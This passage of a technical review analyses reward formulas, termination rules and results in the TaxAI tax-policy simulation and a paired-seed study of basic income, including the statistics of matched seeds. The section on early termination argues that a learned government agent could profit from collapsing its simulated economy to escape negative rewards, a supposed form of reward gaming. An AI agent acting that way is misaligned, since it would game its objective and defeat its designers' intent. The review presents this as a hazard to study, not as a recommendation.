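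Guo and colleagues avoid setting weights for output and equality by multiplying the logarithm of output by 1 minus a joint Gini coefficient for income and wealth. They take the logarithm to keep the numbers small, but it also changes how much output the government would give up for equality. If the Gini coefficient is 0.5 and output is 10 million, the government would accept a 27% loss of output to lower the coefficient by 0.01. It would accept only a 4% loss if output were counted in millions. If the objective used output itself instead of its logarithm, the government would accept a 2% loss in any unit.

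### Early termination as a hidden objective

The rules that end a run early add goals that are not in any of the four reward formulas. One rule ends the run when consumption and government spending together exceed output. With wealth at 6.6 times income, an average household can spend up to 7.6 years' income, counting the current year's. If most households spend 15% of that, they consume more than a year's income, and the run is likely to end. Untrained households that choose their savings at random will usually trigger this rule immediately. The economy can therefore last only if households learn to keep most of what they own, whatever the government's objective.

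Another rule ends the run when the income or wealth Gini passes a limit, whose value the paper doesn't give. A government rewarded for growth has a reason to keep inequality below the limit, because it earns no reward after the run ends. Mi and colleagues call social equity a prerequisite for a long-lasting economy in discussing their growth task. If such a government taxes the rich, the growth reward alone doesn't explain the policy. Luck can also end a run, since a single super-star could push the income Gini above 0.8 under almost any tax.

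The government's incentive to survive weakens once growth slows. In the rearranged formula, the last year's output has the weight γ^T, the same weight it would have if output stayed at that level forever. In a collapse, the government therefore loses only the growth it would still have achieved. Growth must eventually fade, because TaxAI has no technical progress and households can only work and save so much. If output is about to fall, the government scores higher when the run ends first.

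The inequality reward creates the opposite incentive. It is negative in every year unless one of the Gini coefficients is zero, so each additional year lowers the total, and an early collapse scores higher than a full run. The government could cause a collapse by spending so much that demand exceeds output, if the program's bounds on spending allow it. To make a full run score higher than stopping after one year, a penalty for an early end would have to be nearly 40 times as large as a typical year's reward. This incentive follows from the formula, but Mi and colleagues don't report a government that ended its economy on purpose.

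Under the welfare reward, the government's incentive to keep the economy going depends on the unit of money. The logarithm of a household's consumption is 10.8 if it consumes 50,000 dollars, but −3.0 if the program records the same amount as 0.05 million. Changing the unit adds the same constant to every year's reward, which doesn't affect how runs of equal length compare. But it can turn a positive reward negative, which gives the government a reason to end the economy instead of keeping it going.

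Whether a government learns any of this depends on how the algorithm treats the last year of a run. As printed in the paper, the bi-level mean-field algorithm does not record that a run has ended, and it adds an estimate of future reward after every step, including the last. A government trained exactly this way would barely learn that its rewards stop when a run ends. The published code and the other algorithms may handle the last step differently, so two governments with the same reward could have different incentives to keep their economies running.

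*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* removed the rule about excess demand because it ended too many runs while the government was still trying out universal payments to households. The replacement subtracts a penalty from the government's reward:

penalty = λ × tanh(κ), where κ = (C + G − Y) / Y if demand exceeds output, and 0 otherwise

Tanh rises almost in proportion to small values and levels off at 1, so the penalty is about 0.2λ when demand exceeds output by 20% and never more than λ. In most runs the penalty fell to zero after early training, which suggests that the governments learned to keep demand within output. The change also prevents a government from escaping a negative reward by overspending. But it adds another weight, λ, whose value the paper doesn't state, and a penalty that is large relative to a growth reward of 0.03 could be negligible relative to a welfare reward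 in the hundreds.

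## What TaxAI's governments did under each reward

Mi and colleagues tried nine methods on each of TaxAI's four tasks: growth, low inequality, household welfare and the mixture. The main experiments simulate 100 households for up to 300 years. Comparing the same method's results on two tasks should show the reward's effect, but the published tables allow this only for output, and only between the growth and welfare rewards. For the other two tasks, the paper gives training curves and a short description.

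### Nine methods

| Method | How the government and households choose |
|---|---|
| No tax | The government sets no taxes, and households work and save at random |
| Genetic algorithm | The program mixes and mutates the best-scoring tax settings over 200 generations, and households follow a formula |
| IPPO | Every agent learns separately and treats the others as part of the environment |
| MADDPG | The government, the richest 10% of households, the next 40% and the poorer half each have their own network |
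| MAPPO | The government and all households share one network for choosing actions |
| HAPPO, HATRPO, HAA2C | Agents have separate networks but learn from a joint estimate of how good their combined actions were |
| BMFAC | The bi-level mean-field method, which trains households and government in turn |

The last seven methods train the households as well as the government, so two of them may produce different economies under similar taxes because the households learned to behave differently.

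The methods also differ in how much weight the agents give to the future. The discount factor is 0.975 in the paper's general settings but 0.99 in the separate lists for IPPO, MAPPO and the three methods with a joint estimate. At 0.99, growth a hundred years ahead counts for 37% as much as growth today, compared with 8% at 0.975. Two governments with the same reward formula can therefore have somewhat different objectives.

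### One training run under the growth reward

Mi and colleagues trace MADDPG's learning under the growth reward over about 600,000 training steps. In the first 200,000, the government raised taxes on income and wealth, the Gini coefficients for both fell, and the economy lasted longer before a termination rule ended it. Households worked more and consumed less, which lowered their utility. Their extra savings gave the firm more capital, so output rose. Wages fell at first because labour was plentiful, then recovered as capital built up.

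The richest tenth paid much of the new tax and at first worked longer to protect their wealth. Over the next 200,000 steps they cut their hours and consumed far more, although their wealth shrank. After that they worked and consumed more, and their wealth grew again. The other 90% worked slightly more and consumed slightly less throughout.

The table shows the averages per household after training. All figures are in millions except utility.

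| Households | Wealth | Income | Income and wealth tax | Consumption | Labour supply | Yearly utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 10% | 53 | 5.5 | 12 | 44 | 2.3 | 8.7 |
| Next 40% | 21 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 0.64 | 7.1 | −24.1 |
| Poorer half | 9.2 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.23 | 4.9 | −25.6 |

The richest tenth had about six times as much wealth as the poorer half but consumed about 190 times as much. They also supplied less than half as much labour.

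Most of the gap in utility comes from differences in working hours. Utility is the logarithm of consumption minus a third of the cube of working hours, so consuming 190 times as much adds only about 5 points, and the other 29 must come from hours. The averages imply that the rich worked about 3.0 units of time and both other groups about 4.8. A household without savings is best off working 1 unit. The two lower groups' hours are so similar that both may have been at the program's upper limit.

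The households' poor choices of working hours and savings contributed to this result, so it can't be attributed to the growth reward alone, even though that reward ignores both effort and distribution. The poorer half consumed only 2.5% of their wealth in a year. They could have worked as little as the rich, saved less and kept their consumption the same for decades, which would have raised their utility by about 29 points a year. Heavy taxes don't explain why they worked and saved so much.

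The rich didn't help growth either. They accounted for 92% of all consumption, and what they consumed could not be invested. After tax, a household in the top tenth had about 46.5 million to spend or save. It spent about 46.9 million, including consumption tax, which is everything it had, allowing for rounding. The other two groups saved about 97% of what they had. All three saving rates are close to the ends of the allowed range, which suggests that the networks had learned extreme actions rather than a trade-off between the present and the future.

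These figures can't come from a settled economy. The average household earned 5.7 million, paid 6.7 million in tax and consumed 4.8 million, so it lost almost a third of its wealth in a year. A household that spends everything also can't stay in the richest tenth. The 190-fold gap is therefore a snapshot, and the gap in lifetime consumption could be much smaller.

In Mi and colleagues' results for 100 households, MADDPG produced a lower GDP than six other methods, so households in this run gave up a lot of welfare for a mediocre GDP. They nonetheless conclude that MADDPG reaches the highest GDP at the expense of welfare.

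### Output under the growth and welfare rewards

The next table compares output per head, in millions, when the same method runs under each reward.

| Method | Growth reward | Welfare reward |
|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Genetic algorithm | 15 | 12 |
| IPPO | 16 | 8.4 |
| MADDPG | 11 | 1.0 |
| MAPPO | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| HAPPO | 16 | 16 |
| HATRPO | 17 | 17 |
| HAA2C | 14 | 14 |
| BMFAC | 12 | 2.8 |

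With MADDPG, output is eleven times higher under the growth reward than under the welfare reward. It is about four times higher with BMFAC and twice as high with IPPO. The direction of the difference fits the reward formulas, since only the welfare reward subtracts the effort of working.

The two columns are identical for the no-tax economy and for MAPPO, HAPPO, HATRPO and HAA2C. The no-tax figures should match, since nothing in that economy depends on the government's reward, but the matches for the four algorithms need an explanation.

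The paper may report the same runs twice. Separate training runs rarely agree this closely, even when the reward makes no difference. If their outputs typically varied by 10%, the chance that all four pairs would match to two digits would be about 1 in 5,000, and if they varied by 3%, about 1 in 60. The labelling also makes a mix-up possible. One version of the paper names no task in the caption of the first set of figures, and only Mi and colleagues' conference version assigns them to the growth task.

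Another possibility is that the government barely learned. If its taxes stayed close to their starting values and both tasks used the same seeds, the households would have faced nearly the same economy in both. For these four methods, the government's learning rate was set to ten times the households', which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Another possible reason is that all four methods were designed for teams of agents with a shared goal, whereas a government and its taxpayers have different goals. If the program combined everyone's rewards into one score, the utilities of a hundred households would far outweigh a growth reward of a few hundredths. The government would then in effect maximise household welfare in both tasks, whatever its own reward was.

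The paper doesn't mention the matches, so it doesn't settle which explanation is right. Across all seven learning methods, output is on average (geometric mean) about 1.9 times as high under the growth reward. But if the four matches are duplicates, only three methods provide a real comparison, and the average rises to about 4.4. Printing more digits would help distinguish the explanations, because separate runs should differ in the third or fourth digit.

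### Different economies under one reward

Changing the learning algorithm under the welfare reward has a larger effect than any of these changes in reward. Output per head ranges from 1.0 million with MADDPG to 17 million with HATRPO.

| Method, welfare reward | Years | Reported welfare | Welfare per year | Wealth Gini | Income Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0.79 | 0.39 |
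| Genetic algorithm | 200 | 6.9 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| IPPO | 163 | 1,035 | 6.4 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| MADDPG | 204 | 1,345 | 6.6 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| MAPPO | 274 | 3,335 | 12.1 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| HAPPO | 299 | 1,986 | 6.6 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HATRPO | 300 | 1,945 | 6.5 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| HAA2C | 300 | 2,113 | 7.0 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| BMFAC | 293 | 3,722 | 12.7 | 0.48 | 0.50 |

The "welfare per year" column divides the reported welfare by the number of years, because the reported figure is probably a total over many years, although the paper calls it an average. If BMFAC's 3,722 covered a single year, each of the 100 households would have a utility of about 37, which under the published formula requires consuming more than 10¹⁶ units.

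Five of the seven learning methods achieve similar welfare per year, between 6.4 and 7.0, although their economic outputs differ seventeenfold. HATRPO's reported welfare is nearly twice IPPO's mainly because its economy lasts nearly twice as long. Only MAPPO and BMFAC have clearly higher welfare per year, and both produce less than half as much as HATRPO. So low output can accompany high welfare, as one would expect if people work shorter hours. But MADDPG has the lowest output without higher welfare per year, so low output alone doesn't show that a government has pursued welfare successfully.

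Under the welfare reward, the wealth Gini runs from 0.48 to 0.62 across the learning methods, well below the 0.79 of the no-tax economy after one year, even though that reward doesn't contain a Gini coefficient. Wealth inequality also fell early in the growth run. A researcher who saw the wealth Gini fall under the inequality reward would therefore need to check how far it falls under the other rewards before crediting the objective.

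Income inequality in TaxAI depends heavily on the simulation's rules. Its productivity formula includes random shocks that fade slowly, and in the long run these alone produce a Gini coefficient of about 0.55 for productivity. If everyone worked the same hours and paid a flat tax, after-tax wages would have the same Gini. The three methods whose economies lasted about 300 years have income Ginis of 0.53 and 0.54, so their taxes may have done little to change the inequality caused by the shocks.

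Comparing objectives across different methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Comparing IPPO under the growth reward with BMFAC under the welfare reward suggests that pursuing growth raises output almost sixfold, while comparing MAPPO under the growth reward with HATRPO under the welfare reward suggests that it cuts output by more than half. Showing that an objective caused an outcome therefore requires the same method and settings in both runs, and preferably the same effect with more than one method.

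By that standard, the benchmark offers moderate evidence that the growth reward raises output. Three of the learning methods and the genetic algorithm produced higher output under that reward, and no method showed the reverse. The size of the effect is much less certain. One version of the paper says its growth table gives standard deviations, but the table prints only means, so readers can't compare the effect of the reward with the variation between seeds.

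Mi and colleagues report that BMFAC achieved the lowest wealth Gini on the inequality task. They also report that different methods favoured different goals on the mixed task, so two governments with the same reward formula and weights can prioritise different goals within it if they use different learning methods.

### The growth reward again in 2024

The follow-up study by Mi and colleagues in 2024 uses only the growth reward, so the reward formula can't explain any differences in its results. It compares a new learning method with several other policies, including Saez's tax formula and the US federal tax. The table shows averages over ten test runs with 100 households. The highest possible welfare is 100, because the program caps each household's utility at 1.

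| Policy | Output per head | Welfare | Income Gini | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 137,000 | 33 | 0.89 | 1.1 |
| AI Economist method | 126,000 | 73 | 0.88 | 1 |
| US federal tax | 490 billion | 94 | 0.40 | 290 |
| Saez formula | 2.3 trillion | 74 | 0.21 | 300 |
| AI Economist method, pretrained | 4.2 trillion | 97 | 0.54 | 300 |
| New method | 9.6 trillion | 97 | 0.52 | 300 |

The two AI Economist rows use the same reward and learning algorithm, but in the second, the agents first learned to imitate real-world data. With this pretraining, the economy lasted 300 years instead of one and produced 34 million times the output. No change of reward in the 2023 benchmark had anywhere near as large an effect.

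The output figures are not comparable with those from 2023, when the best method reached 17 million with the same number of households. They are also too large for the production function published with TaxAI. Under that function, output per unit of labour could rise only about 60% from its starting point, even if the economy invested everything it produced, but the new method's output is 70 million times that of the no-tax economy. The 2024 program must therefore contain another source of growth, or scale its figures in a way the paper doesn't describe.

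The policies rank differently on output, equality and welfare, and these rankings are more informative than the levels. The new method produced about four times as much as Saez's formula, a gap that amounts to about half a percentage point of growth a year if it built up over 300 years. The new method also produced about twenty times as much as the US tax, yet welfare was less than three points higher. Saez's formula led to the most equal incomes and produced five times as much as the US tax, but welfare was 20 points lower than under the US tax.

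The study also suggests that a government can pursue growth without leaving households badly off. When Mi and colleagues replaced part of their new method with a variant of MADDPG, welfare was 54 out of 100, compared with 98 for the full method in the same test. The full method also earned the government a much higher growth reward.

Exploitability, the paper's measure of how much agents could still gain by changing their own policies, was 0.782 for the MADDPG variant and 0.002 for the full method. So much of the lost welfare seems to come from households that hadn't learned to act in their own interest, as in the 2023 growth run. The cap on utility weakens this evidence, though, because it could hide losses among households that would otherwise score above 1.

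In another experiment, the government kept its trained policy, while households either used a trained policy or copied real-world behaviour. Output per head rose with the share of households that used the trained policy.

Even under a fixed tax schedule, results varied widely with the number of households. Under the US tax, an economy with 100 households lasted 290 years and had an income Gini of 0.40, while one with 1,000 households lasted only one year and had a Gini of 0.89. The schedule has no learned objective, so the difference must come from the number of households or the way they learned to behave.

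### A weak no-tax baseline

Mi and colleagues use the no-tax economy to show the benefits of learned policies, but the households in that economy also act at random instead of learning. Random households usually trigger the rule on excess demand, so the economy's collapse after one year is little evidence of what happens without taxes.

The short run also distorts the other figures. HATRPO's output is four times that of the no-tax economy, but the HATRPO economy had up to 300 years to build up capital, while the no-tax economy had only one. Luck also had no time to drive incomes apart in the no-tax economy, so its income Gini of 0.39, which is lower than that of every learned policy on the welfare task, is not evidence that taxes raise inequality.

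A fair baseline would train households in an economy without taxes, then run it for the full 300 years. The AI Economist study did this by letting households relearn their behaviour under each tax policy, including no tax. In TaxAI, this baseline would show how much of the improvement comes from the government and how much from households learning not to spend everything at once.

The genetic algorithm is a somewhat better comparison because its households follow a sensible fixed rule for work and consumption. On the welfare task, its economy produced more than those of four of the seven learning methods. But its reported welfare is 6.9, while every learning method's is above 1,000. Its economy lasted 200 years, so a short run can't explain the gap. The fixed household rule might explain it, or the program may have calculated welfare differently for the genetic algorithm.

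The 2024 study has stronger baselines. Saez's formula and the US tax each kept an economy of 100 households going for about 300 years. The no-tax economy again ended after about one year, but so did the economies under the US tax with 1,000 households and under the AI Economist method without pretraining, so early collapse is not specific to the absence of taxes.

### Lower tax bills without evasion

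In a separate test, Mi and colleagues placed three kinds of households in the same situations for 300 years, using ten seeds. One kind acted at random, another followed the genetic algorithm's rule, and the third used policies learned by MADDPG. The MADDPG households paid the least tax and had by far the highest utility. The paper describes this as "tax evasion behavior", although its introduction refers to tax avoidance.

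Tax evasion means illegally hiding income or wealth. Households in TaxAI can't do this because the program calculates each household's tax from what it actually earns and owns. The MADDPG households worked and consumed less than the others, so they had less income and consumption to tax.

Working less raises utility even without taxes if a household has been working too much, so a low tax bill may be a side effect. Working less also differs from the tax gaming in the AI Economist, where households moved income between years to pay less tax on the same total. Researchers could test whether TaxAI's households respond to the tax itself by training one population with taxes and another without, then comparing their hours and savings.

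The label could also mislead someone choosing an objective. A government that loses revenue to evasion could recover it through better enforcement, without changing its tax rates. If people pay less because they work less, enforcement recovers nothing, and whether the shorter hours are a problem depends on the objective. They reduce output, which lowers a growth reward, but they can raise a welfare reward.

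## Basic income under three objectives: the matched-seed study of 2025

The TaxAI benchmark leaves open how much of a difference between two governments is due to chance. Sharma (2025), in *Paired Seed Evaluation*, reduced the role of chance by training TaxAI economies in pairs. Both economies in a pair start from the same seed, but only one government can pay a universal basic income. The pairs cover the growth, inequality and mixed rewards. Each reward has 22 seeds and therefore 44 runs. Sharma posted the study on 30 December 2025 and revised it in January 2026. It also has the title *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*

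Sharma's paper is mainly about statistics and makes no policy claims about basic income. Its results are still relevant to the choice of objective because they come from one experiment repeated under three government rewards, with a margin of error for each.

### A basic income of the government's choosing

Sharma let TaxAI's government choose what share of output to pay out as basic income each year, in addition to the five choices it already made on taxes and spending. Mi and colleagues reported output of 12 million per household for the same learning method under the growth reward. At that level, a 5% share would give each household 600,000 the following year. Households receive the money after paying taxes and before deciding how much to save. The government funds the payments through its existing taxes and debt.

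Basic income is a new tool in TaxAI, which, unlike the AI Economist, has no other payment to every household. Sharma also trained separate populations with and without basic income, which Sielmann had not done.

The payment doesn't depend on earnings, so it doesn't change what a household gains from another hour of work. It can still shorten working hours, because a household with other money needs its wages less. Take a household without savings that pays a flat income tax and consumes everything it has. Under TaxAI's utility formula it works 1 unit of time. If it also receives a basic income worth 10% of its after-tax wage for that unit, its best working hours h satisfy

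h² × (h + 0.1) = 1

which gives h = 0.97. If every household cut its hours by 3%, output would fall by about 2% before the amount of capital changed.

Sharma penalizes excess demand instead of ending the run early, both with and without basic income. The comparison within each pair is therefore fair, but the results come from a slightly different economy than the original benchmark's.

The government can set the basic income to zero and change its taxes at the same time. The experiment therefore measures the effect of giving the government the option to pay a basic income, rather than the effect of a payment of a given size. Sharma analyses the outcomes but not the learned policies, so it is unclear how generous the basic income was under each reward.

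### Why matching seeds reduces variance

Four invented seeds show the idea.

| Seed | Wealth Gini without basic income | Wealth Gini with basic income | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | −0.03 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.62 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.70 | −0.04 |

The wealth Gini varies a great deal between seeds, but the change is always close to −0.04. With a different four seeds for each group, one group could easily have more unequal economies by chance, which could hide the change.

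The general rule follows from a short calculation. Let A be the outcome with basic income and B the outcome without it, and let a and b be their distances from their own averages in a given seed. The squared distance of the difference A − B from its average is

(a − b)² = a² + b² − 2ab

Averaging over seeds turns the squares into variances and the product ab into the covariance, which is positive when the seeds that raise A also tend to raise B:

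Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

With separate seeds, A and B are unrelated and the covariance is zero. With matched seeds, it equals the correlation ρ times the two standard deviations. If both standard deviations equal σ, the variance of the average change over n seeds is

separate seeds: 2σ² / n

matched seeds: 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n

A correlation of 0.9 therefore removes 90% of the variance. This technique, known as common random numbers, goes back to simulations in the 1950s, according to *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues, 2024).

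If the correlation is negative, the last term increases the variance, and analysing the runs as if they were unrelated makes the results look more precise than they are. Sharma argues that matching can never hurt, because researchers can analyse the runs this way whenever they find a zero or negative correlation, but this is correct only for a zero correlation. All the correlations reported in this study are strongly positive, so the problem doesn't arise here.

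### The calculation for the mixed reward

Under the mixed reward, the wealth Gini with basic income has a correlation of 0.963 with the wealth Gini without it. The published intervals imply a standard deviation of about 0.095 between seeds. With 22 separate seeds per group, the standard error of the average change would be

0.095 × √(2/22) = 0.029

A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. Over many repetitions of a study, 95% of such intervals would contain the true average change. Without matching, the interval here would be about ±0.057. Matching multiplies its width by √(1 − 0.963), or 0.19, which reduces it to about ±0.011. The published interval is slightly wider, at about ±0.0125, because the two groups don't have exactly the same standard deviation.

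The average change in the wealth Gini is −0.039. The matched interval runs from −0.052 to −0.027, so wealth inequality almost certainly fell. The unmatched interval runs from −0.097 to 0.018, which is consistent with either a fall or a rise.

The matched and unmatched intervals come from the same 44 runs. Sharma ignored which runs shared a seed when calculating the unmatched interval, so the average change is the same for both. Making the unmatched interval as narrow as the matched one would require about 21 times as many runs, or more than 900.

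Matching narrows the interval more for some outcomes than for others. For output under the mixed reward, the correlation is 0.993 and the matched interval is a tenth as wide as the unmatched one. For the wealth Gini under the growth reward, the correlation is 0.681 and the matched interval is about 40% narrower.

### Results under each reward

The table shows the average change when the government can pay a basic income, with matched 95% intervals in brackets.

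| Outcome | Growth reward | Inequality reward | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth Gini | −0.024 (−0.054 to 0.006) | −0.034 (−0.049 to −0.019) | −0.039 (−0.052 to −0.027) |
| Income Gini | 0.001 (−0.031 to 0.032) | 0.002 (−0.021 to 0.026) | −0.022 (−0.044 to −0.000) |
| Output per head | 148,000 (−171,000 to 466,000) | 210,000 (−119,000 to 539,000) | −94,000 (−314,000 to 126,000) |
| Taxes as a share of output, in percentage points | 4.3 (−3.0 to 11.6) | −0.7 (−7.6 to 6.2) | 4.5 (0.8 to 8.1) |

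The wealth Gini clearly fell under the inequality and mixed rewards. The estimated change under the growth reward is also negative, but its interval includes zero.

Sharma writes that both wealth and income inequality fell under the inequality and mixed rewards. The paper's figures support this for wealth but not for income. Under the inequality reward, the income Gini rose by 0.002, with an interval that extends about equally far above and below zero. Income inequality fell only under the mixed reward, and the interval for that fall barely excludes zero.

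The way the program pays the basic income may explain why it affected wealth more than income. The program adds the payment to a household's wealth after calculating income and income tax. If it computes the income Gini from after-tax income, as the original TaxAI does, the Gini excludes the payment. A basic income could then change the income Gini only indirectly, for example through interest on the additional savings, shorter working hours or a different income tax. If the government is rewarded for low inequality, the payment would raise its reward mainly by lowering the wealth Gini.

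Sharma also describes a modest rise in taxes to pay for the basic income. Again, the rise is clear only under the mixed reward. Under the inequality reward, taxes may have fallen, in which case the government must have borrowed more or cut other spending to pay for any basic income.

With twelve results in the table, chance alone could make one or two intervals exclude zero. After a standard correction for twelve tests, which requires a 99.6% interval for each, only the intervals for the two falls in the wealth Gini still exclude zero. The evidence for changes in income inequality and taxes under the mixed reward is weaker and needs checking with new seeds.

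Output does not change detectably under any of the rewards, but the intervals do not rule out a change. If output averages 12 million per household, the interval under the mixed reward runs from a loss of 2.6% to a gain of 1%, which includes the 2% loss from the example of shorter working hours. Under the other two rewards, the largest loss within the interval is about 1.4%. These percentages depend on the assumed level of output, because Sharma's results tables give only the changes. Mi and colleagues obtained 2.8 million with this learning method under the welfare reward, and at that level the same intervals would include losses of more than 10%.

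### When the same seed produces different luck

A seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, but it doesn't fix what the program uses each number for. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) illustrate the problem with a simulated epidemic in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*. The program uses the first number to decide whether person 1 gets infected, the second to set the length of their incubation period, and the third to decide whether person 2 gets infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation period and uses the second number for person 2. Person 2's outcome may then change only because the numbers have shifted.

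Something similar could happen in TaxAI. A government with six choices needs a slightly larger network than one with five, and one more random number each time it tries a new policy. If the program takes all its random numbers from a single sequence, the two economies in a pair would stop getting the same random draws almost as soon as training begins. Runs that end early, for example because a household goes bankrupt, could shift the sequence further.

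According to Klein and colleagues, two simulations that share a seed usually lose much of their correlation after the first difference between them. Sharma's pairs nevertheless have correlations from 0.68 to 0.99 for output and the wealth Gini, so the runs in each pair must share something important. It could be the households' starting wealth or the initial settings of their networks. Or the program may restart the random-number sequence before the final evaluation, which would give both economies the same random draws there even if their training had diverged.

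Misaligned numbers don't bias the average change over many seeds. Buffalo and colleagues stress that each version of a simulation remains valid by itself, but that misalignment undermines comparisons of individual pairs. The intervals may therefore be wider than necessary, but the estimated changes in the wealth Gini are still sound.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend computing each random number from the seed and a label for the event. In TaxAI, a label could be "productivity of household 12 in year 40", and the household would get the same random number for that event whatever the government did. Klein and colleagues used a separate sequence of random numbers for each kind of decision and found that some applications needed less than a tenth as many simulations for the same precision.

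A placebo run would show how well the seeds in TaxAI match. Researchers could give the government the sixth choice but fix the basic income at zero. The two economies in each pair would then follow the same rules, so any difference between them would come from misaligned random numbers or from the extra output in the government's network.

### Does the effect depend on the objective?

Basic income detectably lowered the wealth Gini under two rewards but not under growth. Sharma describes this pattern as "objective-consistent", but the experiment tests only whether basic income has an effect under each reward, not whether the effect differs between rewards. The results therefore don't show that basic income reduces inequality only when the government cares about equality.

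The growth interval runs from −0.054 to 0.006 and contains the whole mixed interval, from −0.052 to −0.027. Overlap by itself doesn't prove that two effects are equal, so the right approach is to calculate an interval for the difference between them. The effect under the mixed reward is larger by 0.015. If the results under the two rewards are unrelated, the margin of error combines as

√(0.030² + 0.0125²) = 0.032

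The difference between the effects is therefore −0.015, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.017. The data are consistent with a much larger effect under the mixed reward, equal effects, or a somewhat larger effect under the growth reward.

Matching the rewards by seed could narrow this interval, since Sharma appears to use the same 22 seeds for all three. But even if the effects under the growth and mixed rewards were perfectly correlated, the variance formula would give a margin of 0.030 − 0.0125, or about 0.017, which is larger than the difference of 0.015. So no reanalysis of these averages by seed could make that difference statistically significant. The same is true of growth and inequality, where the difference is 0.010 and the smallest possible margin is 0.015.

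The income Gini is more promising. The effects on it under the mixed and inequality rewards differ by 0.024, with a margin of error of 0.032 if the two effects are uncorrelated. The difference would be significant if their correlation were above roughly 0.45, and Sharma's individual results would show whether it is.

The test under the growth reward was also weaker than the paper suggests. Sharma reports that about 18 matched seeds give an 80% chance of detecting a change of 0.02 in the wealth Gini under that reward. Given the published interval of ±0.030, however, the chance is less than 30% even with all 22 seeds, and reaching 80% would take about 90 seeds.

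The discrepancy probably comes from how Sharma estimated the precision of smaller studies. Sharma drew many subsets from the 22 seeds and measured how much their averages varied. If a seed can appear only once in a subset, any two subsets of 18 share at least 14 seeds, so their averages will be similar even when the outcomes vary a lot. Allowing for this overlap, the published interval gives a chance of about 80% at 18 seeds, which matches the reported figure.

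If basic income lowered the wealth Gini by 0.02 under the growth reward, this study would have missed the effect more than two times out of three. The lack of a clear result there is therefore weak evidence about whether a government rewarded for growth uses basic income differently.

### A comparison that would separate the objectives

A direct test needs four runs for each seed: the growth and mixed rewards, each with and without basic income. For seed s, the quantity of interest is

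D(s) = (A − B under the mixed reward) − (A − B under the growth reward)

If the wealth Gini falls by 0.05 under the mixed reward and by 0.02 under the growth reward, D is −0.03. The average of D over all seeds, with its interval, shows whether the objective changes the effect of basic income. Sharma has already made the runs for 22 seeds. But a study would need nearly 200 seeds for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.015 if the effects under the two rewards are uncorrelated, and fewer if they are positively correlated.

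An easier comparison would leave out basic income, since each seed already has one run without it under each of the three rewards. Subtracting each seed's wealth Gini under the growth reward from its Gini under the inequality reward would measure the effect of the objective. If the Ginis under the two rewards had a correlation of 0.9 across seeds, 22 seeds would measure the average difference to within about 0.017. The same subtraction for output would measure how much growth a government gives up for equality. Mi and colleagues' benchmark reports output under the inequality reward only as training curves, not as figures for each seed.

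### Do different seeds lead to different tax regimes?

Sharma also compares the effect of basic income with the variation between seeds. The second column below gives the median difference in output per head between the two economies in a pair. The third gives the average distance of a run from the overall mean for that reward.

| Reward | Difference within a pair | Distance from the overall mean | Ratio |
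|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 217,000 | 1,426,000 | 15% |
| Inequality | 164,000 | 1,885,000 | 9% |
| Mixed | 134,000 | 2,195,000 | 6% |

The seed therefore influenced output far more than basic income did. The ratios are higher for the wealth Gini, between 53% and 67%, partly because basic income affected it. Sharma interprets the low ratios to mean that basic income leads to small adjustments within a "shared fiscal regime" and doesn't move the economy to another one. On this view, training can settle into several combinations of taxes, saving and work, and the seed largely determines which one it reaches.

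The ratios understate the differences within pairs because a few large differences have little effect on a median. Under the growth reward, half of the pairs differed by no more than 217,000, but the width of the matched interval implies that at least one differed by about a million. The same is true under the inequality reward. Using the standard deviation for both kinds of variation is fairer and gives ratios of roughly 40% for growth, 33% for inequality and 14% for the mixture. The seed still matters more than basic income, but in a few pairs basic income may have moved the economy to a very different outcome.

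Zheng and colleagues found that AI Economist runs with different seeds but the same map and objective usually learned similar taxes. This need not conflict with Sharma's conclusion, because they compared tax rates, whereas Sharma compares output and inequality. Two governments with identical taxes can have very different output if one population is luckier.

Luck could explain much of the variation between seeds in TaxAI, where productivity shocks last for decades. Once these shocks have built up, they make the total labour supply of 100 households vary between seeds by about 14% in any one year, even if everyone works the same hours. Averaged over 300 years, the variation is about half as large. For comparison, the standard deviation of output under the growth reward is about 1.8 million, or 15% of 12 million.

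Luck is probably not the whole explanation. If the three rewards use the same seeds, household luck should cause a similar percentage spread under each. Yet the standard deviation is about 2.3 million under the inequality reward and 3.6 million under the mixed reward, twice as large as under growth. Luck alone could explain this only if average output differed between the rewards by the same proportions.

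The spread of outcomes also suggests that they don't fall into two equally common regimes. The average distance from the mean is about 80% of the standard deviation for a bell curve, but close to 100% for two equally large groups that lie far apart. The published figures give a ratio near 80% for both output and the wealth Gini under all three rewards, with one exception. However, two regimes with a less even split could also produce 80%.

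The exception is output under the mixed reward, where the ratio is about 60%. This would happen if one or two of the 22 seeds gave results far from all the others. The economies with those seeds might have reached a rare tax regime, or one of their households might have become a super-star. Such outliers would also help explain the correlation of 0.993, since both economies in an outlying pair would be far from the rest. Without the outliers, matching might improve precision much less.

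To separate tax regimes from luck, researchers could evaluate the government and households trained with each seed on the random draws of all 22 seeds. This would give 484 evaluations for each version of the economy and require no new training. Differences in output would reflect learned policies if they depended mainly on the training seed, and luck if they depended mainly on the evaluation seed.

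Comparing the learned tax settings, as Zheng and colleagues did, would then show whether the governments differ or only the households do. If the governments differ, averages over seeds could mislead anyone choosing an objective, because a reward that leads to moderate taxes on average might produce light taxes with some seeds and heavy taxes with others.

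## Economies with several authorities or competing governments

In all the experiments so far, a single government made every policy decision, and nobody could move money out of its reach. Most real governments share power with a central bank, and capital can leave when they raise taxes, so the effect of a government's objective also depends on what other policymakers want.

### Three authorities, each with its own reward

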